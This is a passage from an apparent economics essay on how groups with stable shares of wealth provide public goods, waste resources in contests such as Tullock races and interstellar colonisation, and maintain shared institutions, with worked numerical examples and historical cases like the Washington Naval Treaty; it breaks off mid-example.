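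The amount of the public good is efficient when the private spending that all groups together would give up for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017), a set of lecture notes, calls this condition the Samuelson rule. In the model, a group with private spending x<sub>i</sub> would give up x<sub>i</sub>/G for one more unit, and a unit costs 1. The sum across groups equals 1 when total private spending equals G, so half of all wealth should go to the public good, however many groups there are.

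| Number of groups | Share of each | Voluntary amount of the public good | Private spending of each | Efficient amount | Private spending of each at the efficient amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.5 |

With ten groups, one more unit of the public good would be worth ten units of private spending to the groups combined, but the group that bought it would pay the whole cost and get a tenth of the benefit. The efficient outcome also would not last without enforcement. If nine groups each give 5, the tenth can give nothing and have 10 in private spending and 45 of the public good, which it prefers to the 5 and 50 it would get by also giving 5.

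At the voluntary level, each of the ten groups would need about three times its private spending to be as well off as it would be at the efficient level. With a hundred groups, each would need about 25 times as much. This loss occurs even though every group starts with the same share, gives the same amount and has the same left over. Growth does not close the gap. If everyone's wealth rises tenfold, the voluntary and efficient amounts both rise tenfold, so ten groups still provide only 18% of the efficient amount and a hundred groups provide 2%.

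These percentages depend on the utility function, but the pattern is more general. Hal Varian's economics paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a model in which wealth does not affect willingness to pay. In it, as more identical parties join, the total they provide stays constant while the efficient total rises.

### Why a larger share may change nothing

A group whose tenth of the world's wealth secures little of a shared good would not always secure more by getting a larger share. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that moving income among people who already contribute to a public good changes neither the total amount of the good nor each person's private spending. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Varian generalised the result in 1986, and economists call it the neutrality theorem.

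In the model with two groups, it works out as follows.

| Wealth of A and B | A's gift | B's gift | Public good | A's private spending | B's private spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 and 40 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 80 and 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

When A's wealth rises from 50 to 60, A gives 10 more to the public good and B gives 10 less. A's share of all wealth has risen by ten percentage points, but A is no better off because its private spending and the public good are unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that contributors with the same preferences end up equally well off even if their incomes differ.

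The reason is that a contributor's private spending depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up the contributors' budgets then gives an equation that includes their total wealth but no individual's wealth, like nG + G = 100 in the model, so the solution is the same however they divide the wealth. Warr's proof does not require contributors to have the same tastes.

The neutrality result requires that everyone who gains or loses wealth is already giving, and that nobody loses more than their gift. In the two-group case, neutrality holds as long as each group has at least a third of the wealth. Once group B has less than a third, it stops giving and group A pays for the whole public good, which grows as the distribution becomes more unequal. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, reports a result by Itaya, de Meza and Myles that such inequality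 can raise social welfare. The sum of the two groups' utilities in this model is highest when wealth is divided 75 to 25, though that division would fail a standard that counts only the worse-off group.

The neutral range becomes very narrow when there are many groups. With ten equal groups, each gives 0.9 of its 10 units of wealth, so a group that loses more than 9% of its wealth stops giving. With a hundred groups, the limit is about 1%. The theorem therefore matters most for a few large holders of similar size.

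The neutrality result can also fail within that range. Warr notes that his proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods. Allouch finds that neutrality has limited scope when people benefit only from what their neighbours in a network provide. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result also depends on contributors ignoring how their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods.

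Another assumption is that people care about their own gifts only because of the total. Suppose A values the act of giving and always gives half its wealth, while B cares only about the total. If each has 50, A gives 25, B gives 12.5 and the total is 37.5. If 10 moves from B to A, A gives 30, B gives 5 and the total falls to 35. Bernheim (1986) showed that ruling out motives like A's has "untenable implications". Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that without such motives the fraction of people who give falls to zero as the economy grows, which does not match how people actually give to charity.

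*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which making incomes more or less equal did not change the total amount of the public good provided, as Warr predicted. However, individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. The prediction about totals may therefore be more reliable than the account of individual behaviour behind it.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

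So far the amount of the public good has been the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considers two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Varian illustrates all three rules with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total effort of its builders. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only the laziest builder's effort counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

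Protection from pandemics involves all three rules. The spread of a disease depends roughly on the sum of people's precautions. The escape of a dangerous pathogen can depend on the least careful laboratory. Finding a vaccine may take only one successful team. A group with a tenth of all wealth is in a different position in each case, as the ten-group model shows.

| How contributions combine | Voluntary level | Efficient level | What one group with a 10% share can do |
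|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.1 | 50 | Move the level between 9 and 10 |
| Weakest link | Anything from 0 to 5 | 5 | Lower the level to 0, but never raise it above the lowest other contribution |
| Best shot | 5 | 50 | Provide 5 for everyone by spending half its wealth |

The range for sums is so small because the other groups adjust their gifts. If one group gives nothing, the other nine raise their gifts to 1 each, for a total of 9. If it gives all of its 10, they stop giving, and the total is 10. A group that cares strongly about clean air can therefore raise the level by only about a tenth, even if it gives everything it has. The others may adjust less in practice, as the experiment suggests, but even a gift of 10 that nobody offset would leave the total far below 50.

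Under the weakest-link rule, no group gains by free-riding, since lowering its contribution lowers the level it enjoys. Ten equal groups can reach the efficient level of 5, where each spends half its wealth, but they can also get stuck at any lower level, because no group gains by contributing more than the others. In Coleman's terms, each group has full power to prevent action and very little power to initiate it. Hirshleifer argued that disasters resemble this case, since a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty, and that this explains why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

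Equality matters a good deal here. If nine groups have 11 each and the tenth has 1, the poorest will contribute at most 0.5, which caps the level there however much the others hold. If each of the nine transfers 1 to the poorest, all ten have 10 and can contribute 5, and everyone is better off. But each would rather leave the transfers to the other eight, so the free-rider problem returns. Varian finds a similar effect when costs differ. The party with the highest cost determines the level, so the system becomes less reliable as more parties with varying costs join.

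The best-shot rule is the only one of the three that lets a group achieve something substantial whatever the others do. A group with 10 to spend can fund a vaccine project of 5 by itself. The other nine then contribute nothing, because a smaller project would add nothing and a larger one would cost them too much. All ten would do better to pool their money in one project of 50. Each group would also prefer that another group pay.

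Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in experiments where players took turns contributing. As theory predicts, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. They also observed that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suggested that economists may have assumed that contributions are summed in cases where another rule applied. The model's figures for sums are therefore not forecasts of what people will give.

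### When one large group would pay alone

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay its entire cost, so nobody needs to organise anything. Suppose a warning system for pandemics costs 2 and is worth 100 to the world. A holder with a tenth of the benefit gains 10, so it will build the system even if nobody helps. If the system cost 15, one such holder would not build it alone, but two could agree to share the cost. With a thousand equal beneficiaries, each gains only 0.1, and none would notice whether another had paid. Olson called such a group *latent* because it has a power to act that it cannot use without compulsion or separate rewards.

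This is a good reply for projects that have a fixed size and cost little relative to their benefits. It also depends on how the benefits are distributed, which may differ from how wealth is distributed. A holder of half the world's resources that cares little about clean air will not pay for it.

When the amount can vary, the large holder gives only as much as suits it. If one group has 10 and ninety others have 1 each, the large group gives 5, the small ones give nothing, and the public good reaches a tenth of its efficient level. Olson called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small". He thought it could help explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO, and why such bodies constantly complain of too little money. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) trace the exploitation of rich countries by poor ones to Warr's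 neutrality, and find that the shortfall is particularly serious when there are many countries.

The large group would gain little by threatening to give less unless the small groups give more. It would suffer most from carrying out the threat, so Olson expected the small groups not to believe it.

Paying alone can also reduce the large group's share. After its gift, it has 5 left out of the 95 in private hands, or about 5%. If these are lasting assets rather than one year's income, the group has lost nearly half its share to groups that paid nothing. This is the problem Finnveden raised about small groups that contribute less. It gives a holder determined to keep its proportion of the world's resources a reason not to pay.

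The small groups could gain by giving up some of their share. Faias and colleagues describe such a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. In this example, if each of the ninety transfers a tenth of its wealth to the large group, the large group has 19 and gives 9.5. The public good nearly doubles, and everyone is better off, including those whose shares fell. But no small group would make the transfer alone, because its 0.1 would raise the public good by only 0.05. They would need a treaty or some other binding agreement.

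### When technology makes exclusion easier

Many public goods are public only because charging for them is too difficult. Broadcasters once had no way to stop people from watching for free, but encryption let them sell subscriptions. Better sensors, contracts and payment systems might make it possible to charge for other goods, so that groups could buy what they wanted with their own shares.

Exclusion can get a good produced, but it wastes some of the benefit if the good is non-rival. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, explains that serving one more user costs nothing, so keeping anyone out is inefficient. Suppose a vaccine design costs 20 to develop and nothing to copy. Five groups value it at 7 each and five at 3 each. A seller that must charge everyone the same price earns 35 at a price of 7 and 30 at a price of 3, so it charges 7. The five groups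 that value the design at 3 go without, losing 15 in benefits that would have cost nothing to provide. This is still better than having no vaccine design, and a seller that could charge each group a different price might serve them all. Either way, the seller relies on patents and courts, which are themselves shared goods.

Sometimes technology offers only a private substitute for a shared good. A group can filter the air in its buildings without cleaning the atmosphere, or shelter its members without stopping an outbreak. Suppose ten groups each value protection from a pandemic at 6. Stopping it at the source would cost 20, too much for any one group, while a sealed shelter costs 4 per group. If the groups cannot agree to share the cost of stopping it, each buys a shelter. Together they spend 40 instead of 20, and their members stay indoors until the outbreak ends.

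## Competition that burns resources while shares stay the same

Free-riding keeps groups from making gains, and competition can use up what they already have. The premise of fixed possibilities implies that competition mostly decides who gets what and hardly changes the total. Whether that is right depends on how many resources rivals use trying to win.

### The Tullock contest

Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, such as an unclaimed source of energy. Each spends resources it cannot recover and receives a fraction of the prize equal to its fraction of the total spending. If the prize is indivisible, this fraction is the rival's chance of winning it. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the model in 1980 to study the pursuit of privileges such as monopolies and subsidies, but it also fits many other rivalries in which the biggest spender does best, including arms races and races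 to build AI.

If one rival spends x and the others together spend X, its net gain is V × x/(x + X) − x.

1. Spending a little more costs the rival 1 per unit and brings in more of the prize at the rate V × X/(x + X)². The rival stops when this rate has fallen to 1.
2. If all n rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount, so X = (n − 1)x and total spending is nx.
3. The condition in the first step then becomes (n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1, so each rival spends x = (n − 1)V/n².
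4. Together they spend (n − 1)V/n. Each receives V/n and keeps V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n².

With a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All together spend | Each receives | Each keeps after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

If the rivals had divided the prize equally, each would have kept 50 in a group of two, or 10 in a group of ten. Their shares are equal whether they compete or divide the prize. For example, if ten groups start with 20 each, each has 21 after the contest and would have had 30 after a peaceful division, but in both cases each owns a tenth of the total.

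No rival benefits from cutting its spending alone. If two rivals each spend 25 and one cuts to 15, its net gain falls from 25 to 22.5. Each rival also has an incentive to break an agreement to spend little. If two rivals agree to spend 1 each, both keep 49, but one that secretly spends 9 receives 90 and keeps 81.

*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) reviews a more general version in which a number r sets how strongly differences in spending affect the division of the prize. Each rival who spends x gets a share proportional to x<sup>r</sup>. With n rivals, equilibrium spending is r times as high as when r is 1, as long as r is at most n/(n − 1). Two rivals together waste a quarter of the prize's value if r is 0.5, half if it is 1 and all of it if it is 2. The waste therefore depends on how the contest translates spending into shares, as well as on the number of rivals.

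So far each rival has tried to maximise its own gain, but a group determined to keep its share of the world's resources also cares how much its rivals gain. Leininger models this by having each rival maximise the difference between its own net gain and the average net gain of the others. Winning now also keeps the prize from a rival, which raises the value of winning from V to nV/(n − 1). With this value in the spending formula and r = 1, each rival spends V/n, so total spending is V however many rivals there are. If the prize is 100, two rivals spend 50 each and receive 50 each, so neither makes a net gain. If r is above 1, the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth.

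Rivals who care only about their gains relative to each other are playing a zero-sum game, like the players in Taylor's theorem. By their own standard, burning the whole prize is no worse than splitting it equally, because neither ends up ahead either way. The same behaviour can arise even if nobody cares about relative gains. Leininger explains that if strategies spread because their users do better than their neighbours, selection favours the strategy that maximises relative gains.

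Actual spending differs from these predictions in both directions. According to Dickson and colleagues, people in experiments, where the stakes are small, routinely spend more than the standard model predicts. When the prize is large, rivals tend to spend less relative to its value, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues explain both patterns by diminishing marginal utility: each further unit of the prize matters less to someone who already has a lot. If so, groups whose wants are easy to satisfy would waste less on a race for galaxies than the formula predicts, but groups that always want more would not.

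### Hanson's model of interstellar colonisation

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models competition to colonise the rest of the universe as a wave spreading outwards from one origin. Colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that can build a colony from local materials. The seeds land at "oases", places with concentrated resources, such as stars. Each new colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds.

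Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that colonists differ in their aims, act independently and pass their aims on, and that technology has stopped improving. Finally, he assumes the wave has lasted long enough that selection has left only colonists with the fastest sustainable strategy at the front.

His first result is that, at a stable frontier, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony. If two survived, a lineage could give up some of this growth for speed, for instance by launching earlier or flying farther between stops. Its descendants would pull ahead and occupy the frontier. This continues until there is no growth left to give up. If only one seed in a million arrives, each colony launches a million, and the resources it grew at the oasis go into replacing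 the seeds lost on the way.

Hanson tried to explain how a wave of alien colonists might have passed our region long ago and left so much unused. In his account, colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that selection gave their ancestors, so they try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up resources that support rapid growth and leave those that take a long time to develop, perhaps including most starlight.

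Two equally fast populations could each hold half of such a frontier indefinitely, and neither would have anything to spare for other purposes. Competition would then have greatly changed what the groups could achieve without changing their shares.

The result depends heavily on the lack of property rights. If the groups divided the unclaimed galaxies in advance, each could settle its own part at its own pace. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Wei Dai asked him whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), that he doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but someone would have to work out a model.

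The number of stops on the journey also matters, because selection needs many generations to work. Hanson's seeds make short hops, so they go through many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers civilisations that can reach distant galaxies directly, with few generations in between. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully travel, and a civilisation could reach that speed by consuming a region very small compared with the one it could then settle. Sandberg therefore does not expect fast settlement to waste a significant part of the universe's resources. He allows for an exception when competitors have reached the speed limit and launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning.

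However, his analysis casts some doubt on whether shares would stay the same. If two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the richer one can send a faster probe to every target and take them all, unless the poorer group surprises it or both groups' probes have reached the speed limit. A group with 49% of the resources could end up with almost none of the new galaxies.

Hanson himself later qualified this picture in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which points out that colonists can stay competitive while leaving a tiny fraction of their resources behind. If a few settlers remain at some oases, they can eventually fill the regions the wave has passed through. He claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. The model is better evidence that waste on this scale is possible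 than that it is likely.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have sometimes stopped such a race by agreeing to smaller forces in fixed proportions. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan competed to build battleships. The US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022) recount in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that voters feared another arms race and governments were short of money. A 1919 American plan would have added more than 50 major warships and overtaken the British fleet.

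The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922. It limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3 for the first three countries, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building a new capital ship for ten years. The following figures for the three largest navies come from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

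| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed capital ships on the treaty's lists | 33 | 42 | 20 |
| Completed ships to scrap at once | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfinished or planned ships to give up | 13 | 4 | 14 |
| Tonnage kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Eventual limit in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

A reference article from the publisher EBSCO describes the ratio as approximately the existing balance, which is close to the truth for the United States and Japan. The completed ships on the lists are in a ratio of 5 to 6.4 to 3.0 for the United States, Britain and Japan, though this count treats old and new ships equally. Britain gave up a lead, but it might soon have lost it anyway because the Americans had far more ships under construction.

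The negotiators agreed that the building race was wasteful much sooner than they agreed on shares. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan welcomed the pause in building but objected to the ratio and wanted to keep the *Hood* and the *Mutsu*, and both ships were retained. Japan had calculated that it needed 70% of either rival's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, reports that Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a ban on new bases. The ban covered Hong Kong, several groups of Japanese islands, and most American islands in the Pacific, but not Hawaii. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, also saw an advantage in mutual cuts because they would make the American fleet smaller and so less of a threat.

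The Washington Naval Treaty required the three largest navies to dispose of 45 completed capital ships and abandon 31 that were unfinished or only planned. *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a presentation by the wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons, more than those three navies kept. The saving was smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the rivalry moved to other types of ship.

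Aircraft carriers had their own limits, again in the ratio 5:5:3, but the navies had few carriers, so they had plenty of room to build more. The treaty let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. The Americans turned the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into carriers, and the Japanese did the same with the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Smaller warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. The treaty set no limit on their number, as Costlow (2022) notes in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, and the navies built many more cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

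A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit these ships. France and Italy stayed away, and the others could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits for them and extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. The Washington treaty ran only to the end of 1936 and allowed any party to withdraw with two years' notice. Japan, which had resented its ratio from the start, gave notice in 1934, after invading Manchuria. Somogyi and Blanton describe how Japan then built large carriers free of treaty limits, while Italy and France built heavier battleships and the United States expanded its own programme.

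The treaty is good evidence that rivals can cut the cost of competition without first settling their differences. For over a decade, its members kept roughly the same relative strength in battleships while spending much less. The treaty ended partly because one member no longer accepted its share. Stable shares would remove that problem, but rivals would still tend to shift their spending to whatever an agreement leaves out.

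### Rivals who want the waste

Carlsmith calls competition *negative-sum* when every participant would be better off ending it, and gives arms races and the race to colonise space as examples. He considers it the easier problem because nobody wants the waste, and he hopes that better technology will help rivals make credible and stable commitments.

His harder problem is a rival whose values give it an advantage, such as his resource-burning locusts. A small change to the Tullock contest shows why such a rival threatens others' shares of the resources as well as the total. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100. One counts each unit it spends as a full loss, as before. The other enjoys expansion so much that spending a unit feels like losing only a quarter of one.

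| | Ordinary rival against its equal | Ordinary rival against one that minds spending a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rival spends | 25 | 16 |
| Opponent spends | 25 | 64 |
| Ordinary rival receives | 50 | 20 |
| Ordinary rival keeps after costs | 25 | 4 |

Rivals that dislike waste equally stop spending at the same point and split the prize evenly. If one minds waste less, it keeps spending after the other has stopped, and in this example it spends 64 and takes 80% of a prize worth 100. The other rival could match that spending and get half the prize, but it would have spent 64 to gain 50. Strategy-stealing was meant to let it keep its share and still have resources left to use, but here it can't do both.

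The opponent in this example would still accept a deal. In the contest it receives 80 and counts its spending as a loss of 16, for a net gain of 64. If both sides agreed to spend nothing and divide the prize 80 to 20, it would gain 80 and the ordinary rival 20, so both would be better off, although the shares would still be unequal. A full locust doesn't count its spending as a loss, so it would gain nothing from a promise to reduce the waste. Carlsmith adds that an arms race with locusts has the same problem, because they like building weapons.

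Other values can also put people at a disadvantage. Some people refuse to lie or cause suffering to win, and a less scrupulous rival can outgrow them without wasting anything. An agreement that only reduces waste would not remove this disadvantage.

Carlsmith concedes that locusts are a slightly unfair example, since he has picked a rival that values what everyone else would agree to stop. Such creatures may never exist, but competition pushes agents to become more like them, since those who come to value growth for its own sake may outgrow those who see it as a means. Hanson's frontier is an extreme case. Carlsmith counts the race to colonise space as negative-sum, and at first it may well be, because the early colonists would prefer to slow down. After enough generations of selection, the colonists at the front would care mainly about staying there, and few would want an agreement to slow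 down.

The remedy for locusts is to stop people from creating them or to keep them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a lot of this, but it frightens him because anyone with the power to do it could also impose tyranny or stagnation.

### Hard conquest and foresight

A common reply is that waste has natural limits because it is hard to take resources from someone who already holds them. If defence takes few resources, groups need not arm heavily. Suppose each of two groups can try to seize 100 from the other. The difference between winning and losing is then 200, and by the contest formula each group spends 50. On average the gains and losses cancel, so both groups end up 50 poorer. They would each keep that 50 if conquest were impossible.

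Conquest in space may well be hard. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take claimed resources, since an owner could destroy them before the invader arrived. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. The commenter therefore estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare.

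When conquest is difficult, arriving first becomes more valuable because the first owner can keep its claim, so rivals still race for unclaimed resources. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that invading even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it gains, yet his colonists still burn what they can to reach new ones. Difficult conquest confines the waste to unclaimed resources. That would be a considerable limit on Earth, where most land already has an owner, but it is hardly a limit for the universe unless rivals soon reach a speed that using more resources cannot improve, as Sandberg expects.

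Foresight alone does not prevent the loss either. The rivals in the Tullock contest predict one another's spending correctly, and ten of them still burn 90% of the prize. Foresight only keeps them from knowingly spending more than they expect to win, and if they misjudge their chances, they can together spend more than the prize is worth. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models rivals who overestimate the effect of their own spending. If each of ten rivals thinks its spending counts double, the equations give a total of about 149 for a prize of 100. With only two rivals, the same mistake lowers total spending slightly, from 50 to about 44, because each thinks it can win with less.

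Foresight helps more when the rivals meet repeatedly. Suppose two rivals compete for a new prize of 100 every year and agree to spend nothing, so each receives 50. A rival that breaks the agreement can take almost the whole 100 by spending very little, but if the agreement then collapses for good, it nets only 25 in each later year. A rival therefore loses by breaking the agreement if it values next year's income at more than two thirds of this year's. With ten rivals, the threshold rises to about 91%, so the agreement needs more patient members. Members also need to notice a breach. The Washington treaty required each power to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement capital ship, and how large the ship was.

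If a group can claim a galaxy once and hold it for ever, the others get no second round in which to retaliate, so agreement would have to come before the race. Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced ships can overtake anyone who leaves early against the rules. As growth slows, early leavers get harder to catch, and threats or rewards from home eventually stop reaching them. Sandberg, who is more optimistic about the resources travel would require, also warns that major waste could result if groups lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules.

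## The upkeep of shared institutions when private holdings are secure

Ground rules like property rights do little unless other groups respect them or somebody enforces them. A group that still owns a tenth of the world's resources after a century must have had some protection throughout. Perhaps courts and land registers kept working, or rivals feared retaliation, or the group paid for its own guards. The assumption that shares stay stable is therefore partly an assumption about institutions, and using it to infer that secure owners will maintain those institutions would be circular.

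The assumption also covers only the institutions that owners need to protect their holdings. A country can enforce contracts between large landowners while its courts turn tenants away, and it can keep an accurate land register without holding elections. Courts open to everyone, fair elections, competent public administration and honest public information are largely public goods, so every group has some reason to free-ride. A wealthy group has a further reason to neglect them if it can buy private substitutes.

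### Leaving instead of complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company, organisation or government can leave (*exit*) or press for improvement (*voice*). Loyalty makes them more willing to stay and complain. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways remained inefficient even though lorries were taking their customers. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so managers no longer heard their complaints. The railways could afford to lose them because the state covered the deficits.

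Public services often have the same weakness. If the most demanding parents move their children to private schools but go on paying taxes, the public schools lose their strongest critics but no revenue, and officials may even welcome having fewer complaints. A wealthy group could similarly take its disputes to private arbitrators, hire guards and pay analysts for reliable information. It would still depend on public institutions to some extent, though this is easy to overlook while they work. An arbitrator cannot make a reluctant loser pay without a court to enforce the ruling, and a well-informed group still lives under governments elected by badly informed voters.

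*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, that governments listen only to people who could leave. In the game, a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can accept the loss, which is worth 0, leave, which is worth E, or complain, which reduces the citizen's payoff by c. Leaving can include emigrating, moving money or withdrawing political support. If the citizen complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the complaint, in which case the citizen decides whether to stay. A citizen who stays loyal, for example by continuing to invest, is worth L to the government.

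With c at 0.2, the outcomes include the following.

| Value of leaving to the citizen (E) | Value of loyalty to the government (L) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | The citizen complains and the government returns the benefit |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | The citizen leaves without complaining |
| −0.1 | 2 | The citizen stays and says nothing |
| 0.9 | 2 | The citizen leaves without complaining |

A complaint succeeds only if the government needs the citizen and the citizen could credibly leave. The last row is closest to Hirschman's case. The government would give in, but the citizen's alternative is so good that complaining is not worth the effort.

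Even owners who successfully press a government may obtain protection only for themselves. In an example from Clark and colleagues, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 accommodated technologically sophisticated industries, because their skilled people could leave, but preyed on the general population. The outcome was better in seventeenth-century England, where the crown had to bargain with merchants and wool producers because it could not easily count or tax their assets. Rulers in this position may accept a parliament that can constrain them, because otherwise investors have no reason to trust their promises about future taxes. Owners who expect their government to need them less in future therefore have a reason to demand lasting institutions now.

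The game mostly leaves out people who organise because they cannot leave. A ruler who multiplies the price of water may provoke a revolt among people who have no other supply, and the ruler can take even a small protest as a warning to stop. Clark and colleagues assume that citizens either have no difficulty acting together or have already overcome it, so their result does not show that people without an exit are always powerless.

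### Rich and poor against the middle

Private alternatives can also change how people vote on public budgets. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, study a service, such as schooling, whose quality depends on a majority vote. Households can buy a private version instead but still pay tax towards the public one.

Richer households want better schools, but an income tax also makes them pay more for each improvement. The result of the vote on school spending depends on which effect is stronger. In this example, five income groups of equal size vote on spending, and the richest group then moves to private schools.

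| Income group | Preferred spending if the wish for quality dominates | After the richest leave | Preferred spending if the tax cost dominates | After the richest leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Richest | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Result of the vote | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

If the wish for quality outweighs the tax cost, the richest group wants the most spending while it uses the schools. Once it stops using them, it would rather pay nothing. It then votes with the two poorest groups, who would rather keep the money for other things, and together they outvote the middle and fourth groups and cut spending from 6 to 4. If the tax cost outweighs the wish for quality, the richest group already wanted less spending than the middle group, so its departure does not change the result.

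The example simplifies in two ways. When some families leave but keep paying tax, the schools have more money for each remaining pupil, which softens the effect of a cut. The richest group might also return if the schools became good enough, so it may prefer either very high spending or none. As a result, there may be no level of spending that a majority prefers to every other.

Courts could lose support in a similar way. Large companies can use arbitration, and poor households may rarely be able to afford a lawsuit, so both might accept a smaller court budget, which would hurt shopkeepers and small employers. But this mechanism works only where voters control budgets, so it can't explain why people would maintain elections.

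Private spending threatens a public service less when it adds to that service than when it replaces it. Someone who buys a burglar alarm, for example, still wants the police to come. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Public Provision of Private Goods*, find that a majority prefers public provision with private supplements to a purely public or purely private system, and that total spending on the good is highest under the mixed system. A wealthy group's own guards therefore harm public policing more if they replace the police than if they assist them.

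### Owners who do not support the rule of law

Russia's reforms of the 1990s came close to testing whether owners will demand the institutions that protect property. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang?*, recount that by July 1994 the government had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, about 70% of Russian industry, into joint-stock companies before setting up institutions that could hold their managers to account. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that this order made sense, because private owners would lobby for such institutions once they had something to protect.

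Many managers stripped their companies of assets. Russia adopted laws to protect shareholders in 1995 and 1996 but hardly enforced them. Between 1995 and 2001, more than $15 billion, about 5% of GDP, left the country each year. In a 1999 survey, 75% of firms in Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Ukraine were not confident that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights.

Hoff and Stiglitz argue that someone might steal Gazprom, the giant gas company, rather than make billions by running it, because nobody can count on those billions without reliable property rights. In their model, each owner either invests to build value or strips assets and moves the money somewhere safe. Owners who build value want the rule of law, while those who strip assets don't need it and might find that it gets in their way. Each owner ignores how choosing to build or strip affects everyone else,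 so the rule of law is a public good even among the owners it would enrich.

Their numerical example works as follows.

1. If a fraction x of owners strip assets, the state establishes the rule of law with probability (1 − x)².
2. Building is worth 1 with the rule of law and 1/4 without it, so its expected value is 1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − x)².
3. Stripping is worth the same with or without the rule of law, but some owners are better at it than others. Its value is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
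4. Owners strip if that is worth more to them than building. The fraction who strip is therefore x = 3/4 − 3/4 × (1 − x)².
5. This equation has two solutions, x = 0 and x = 2/3.

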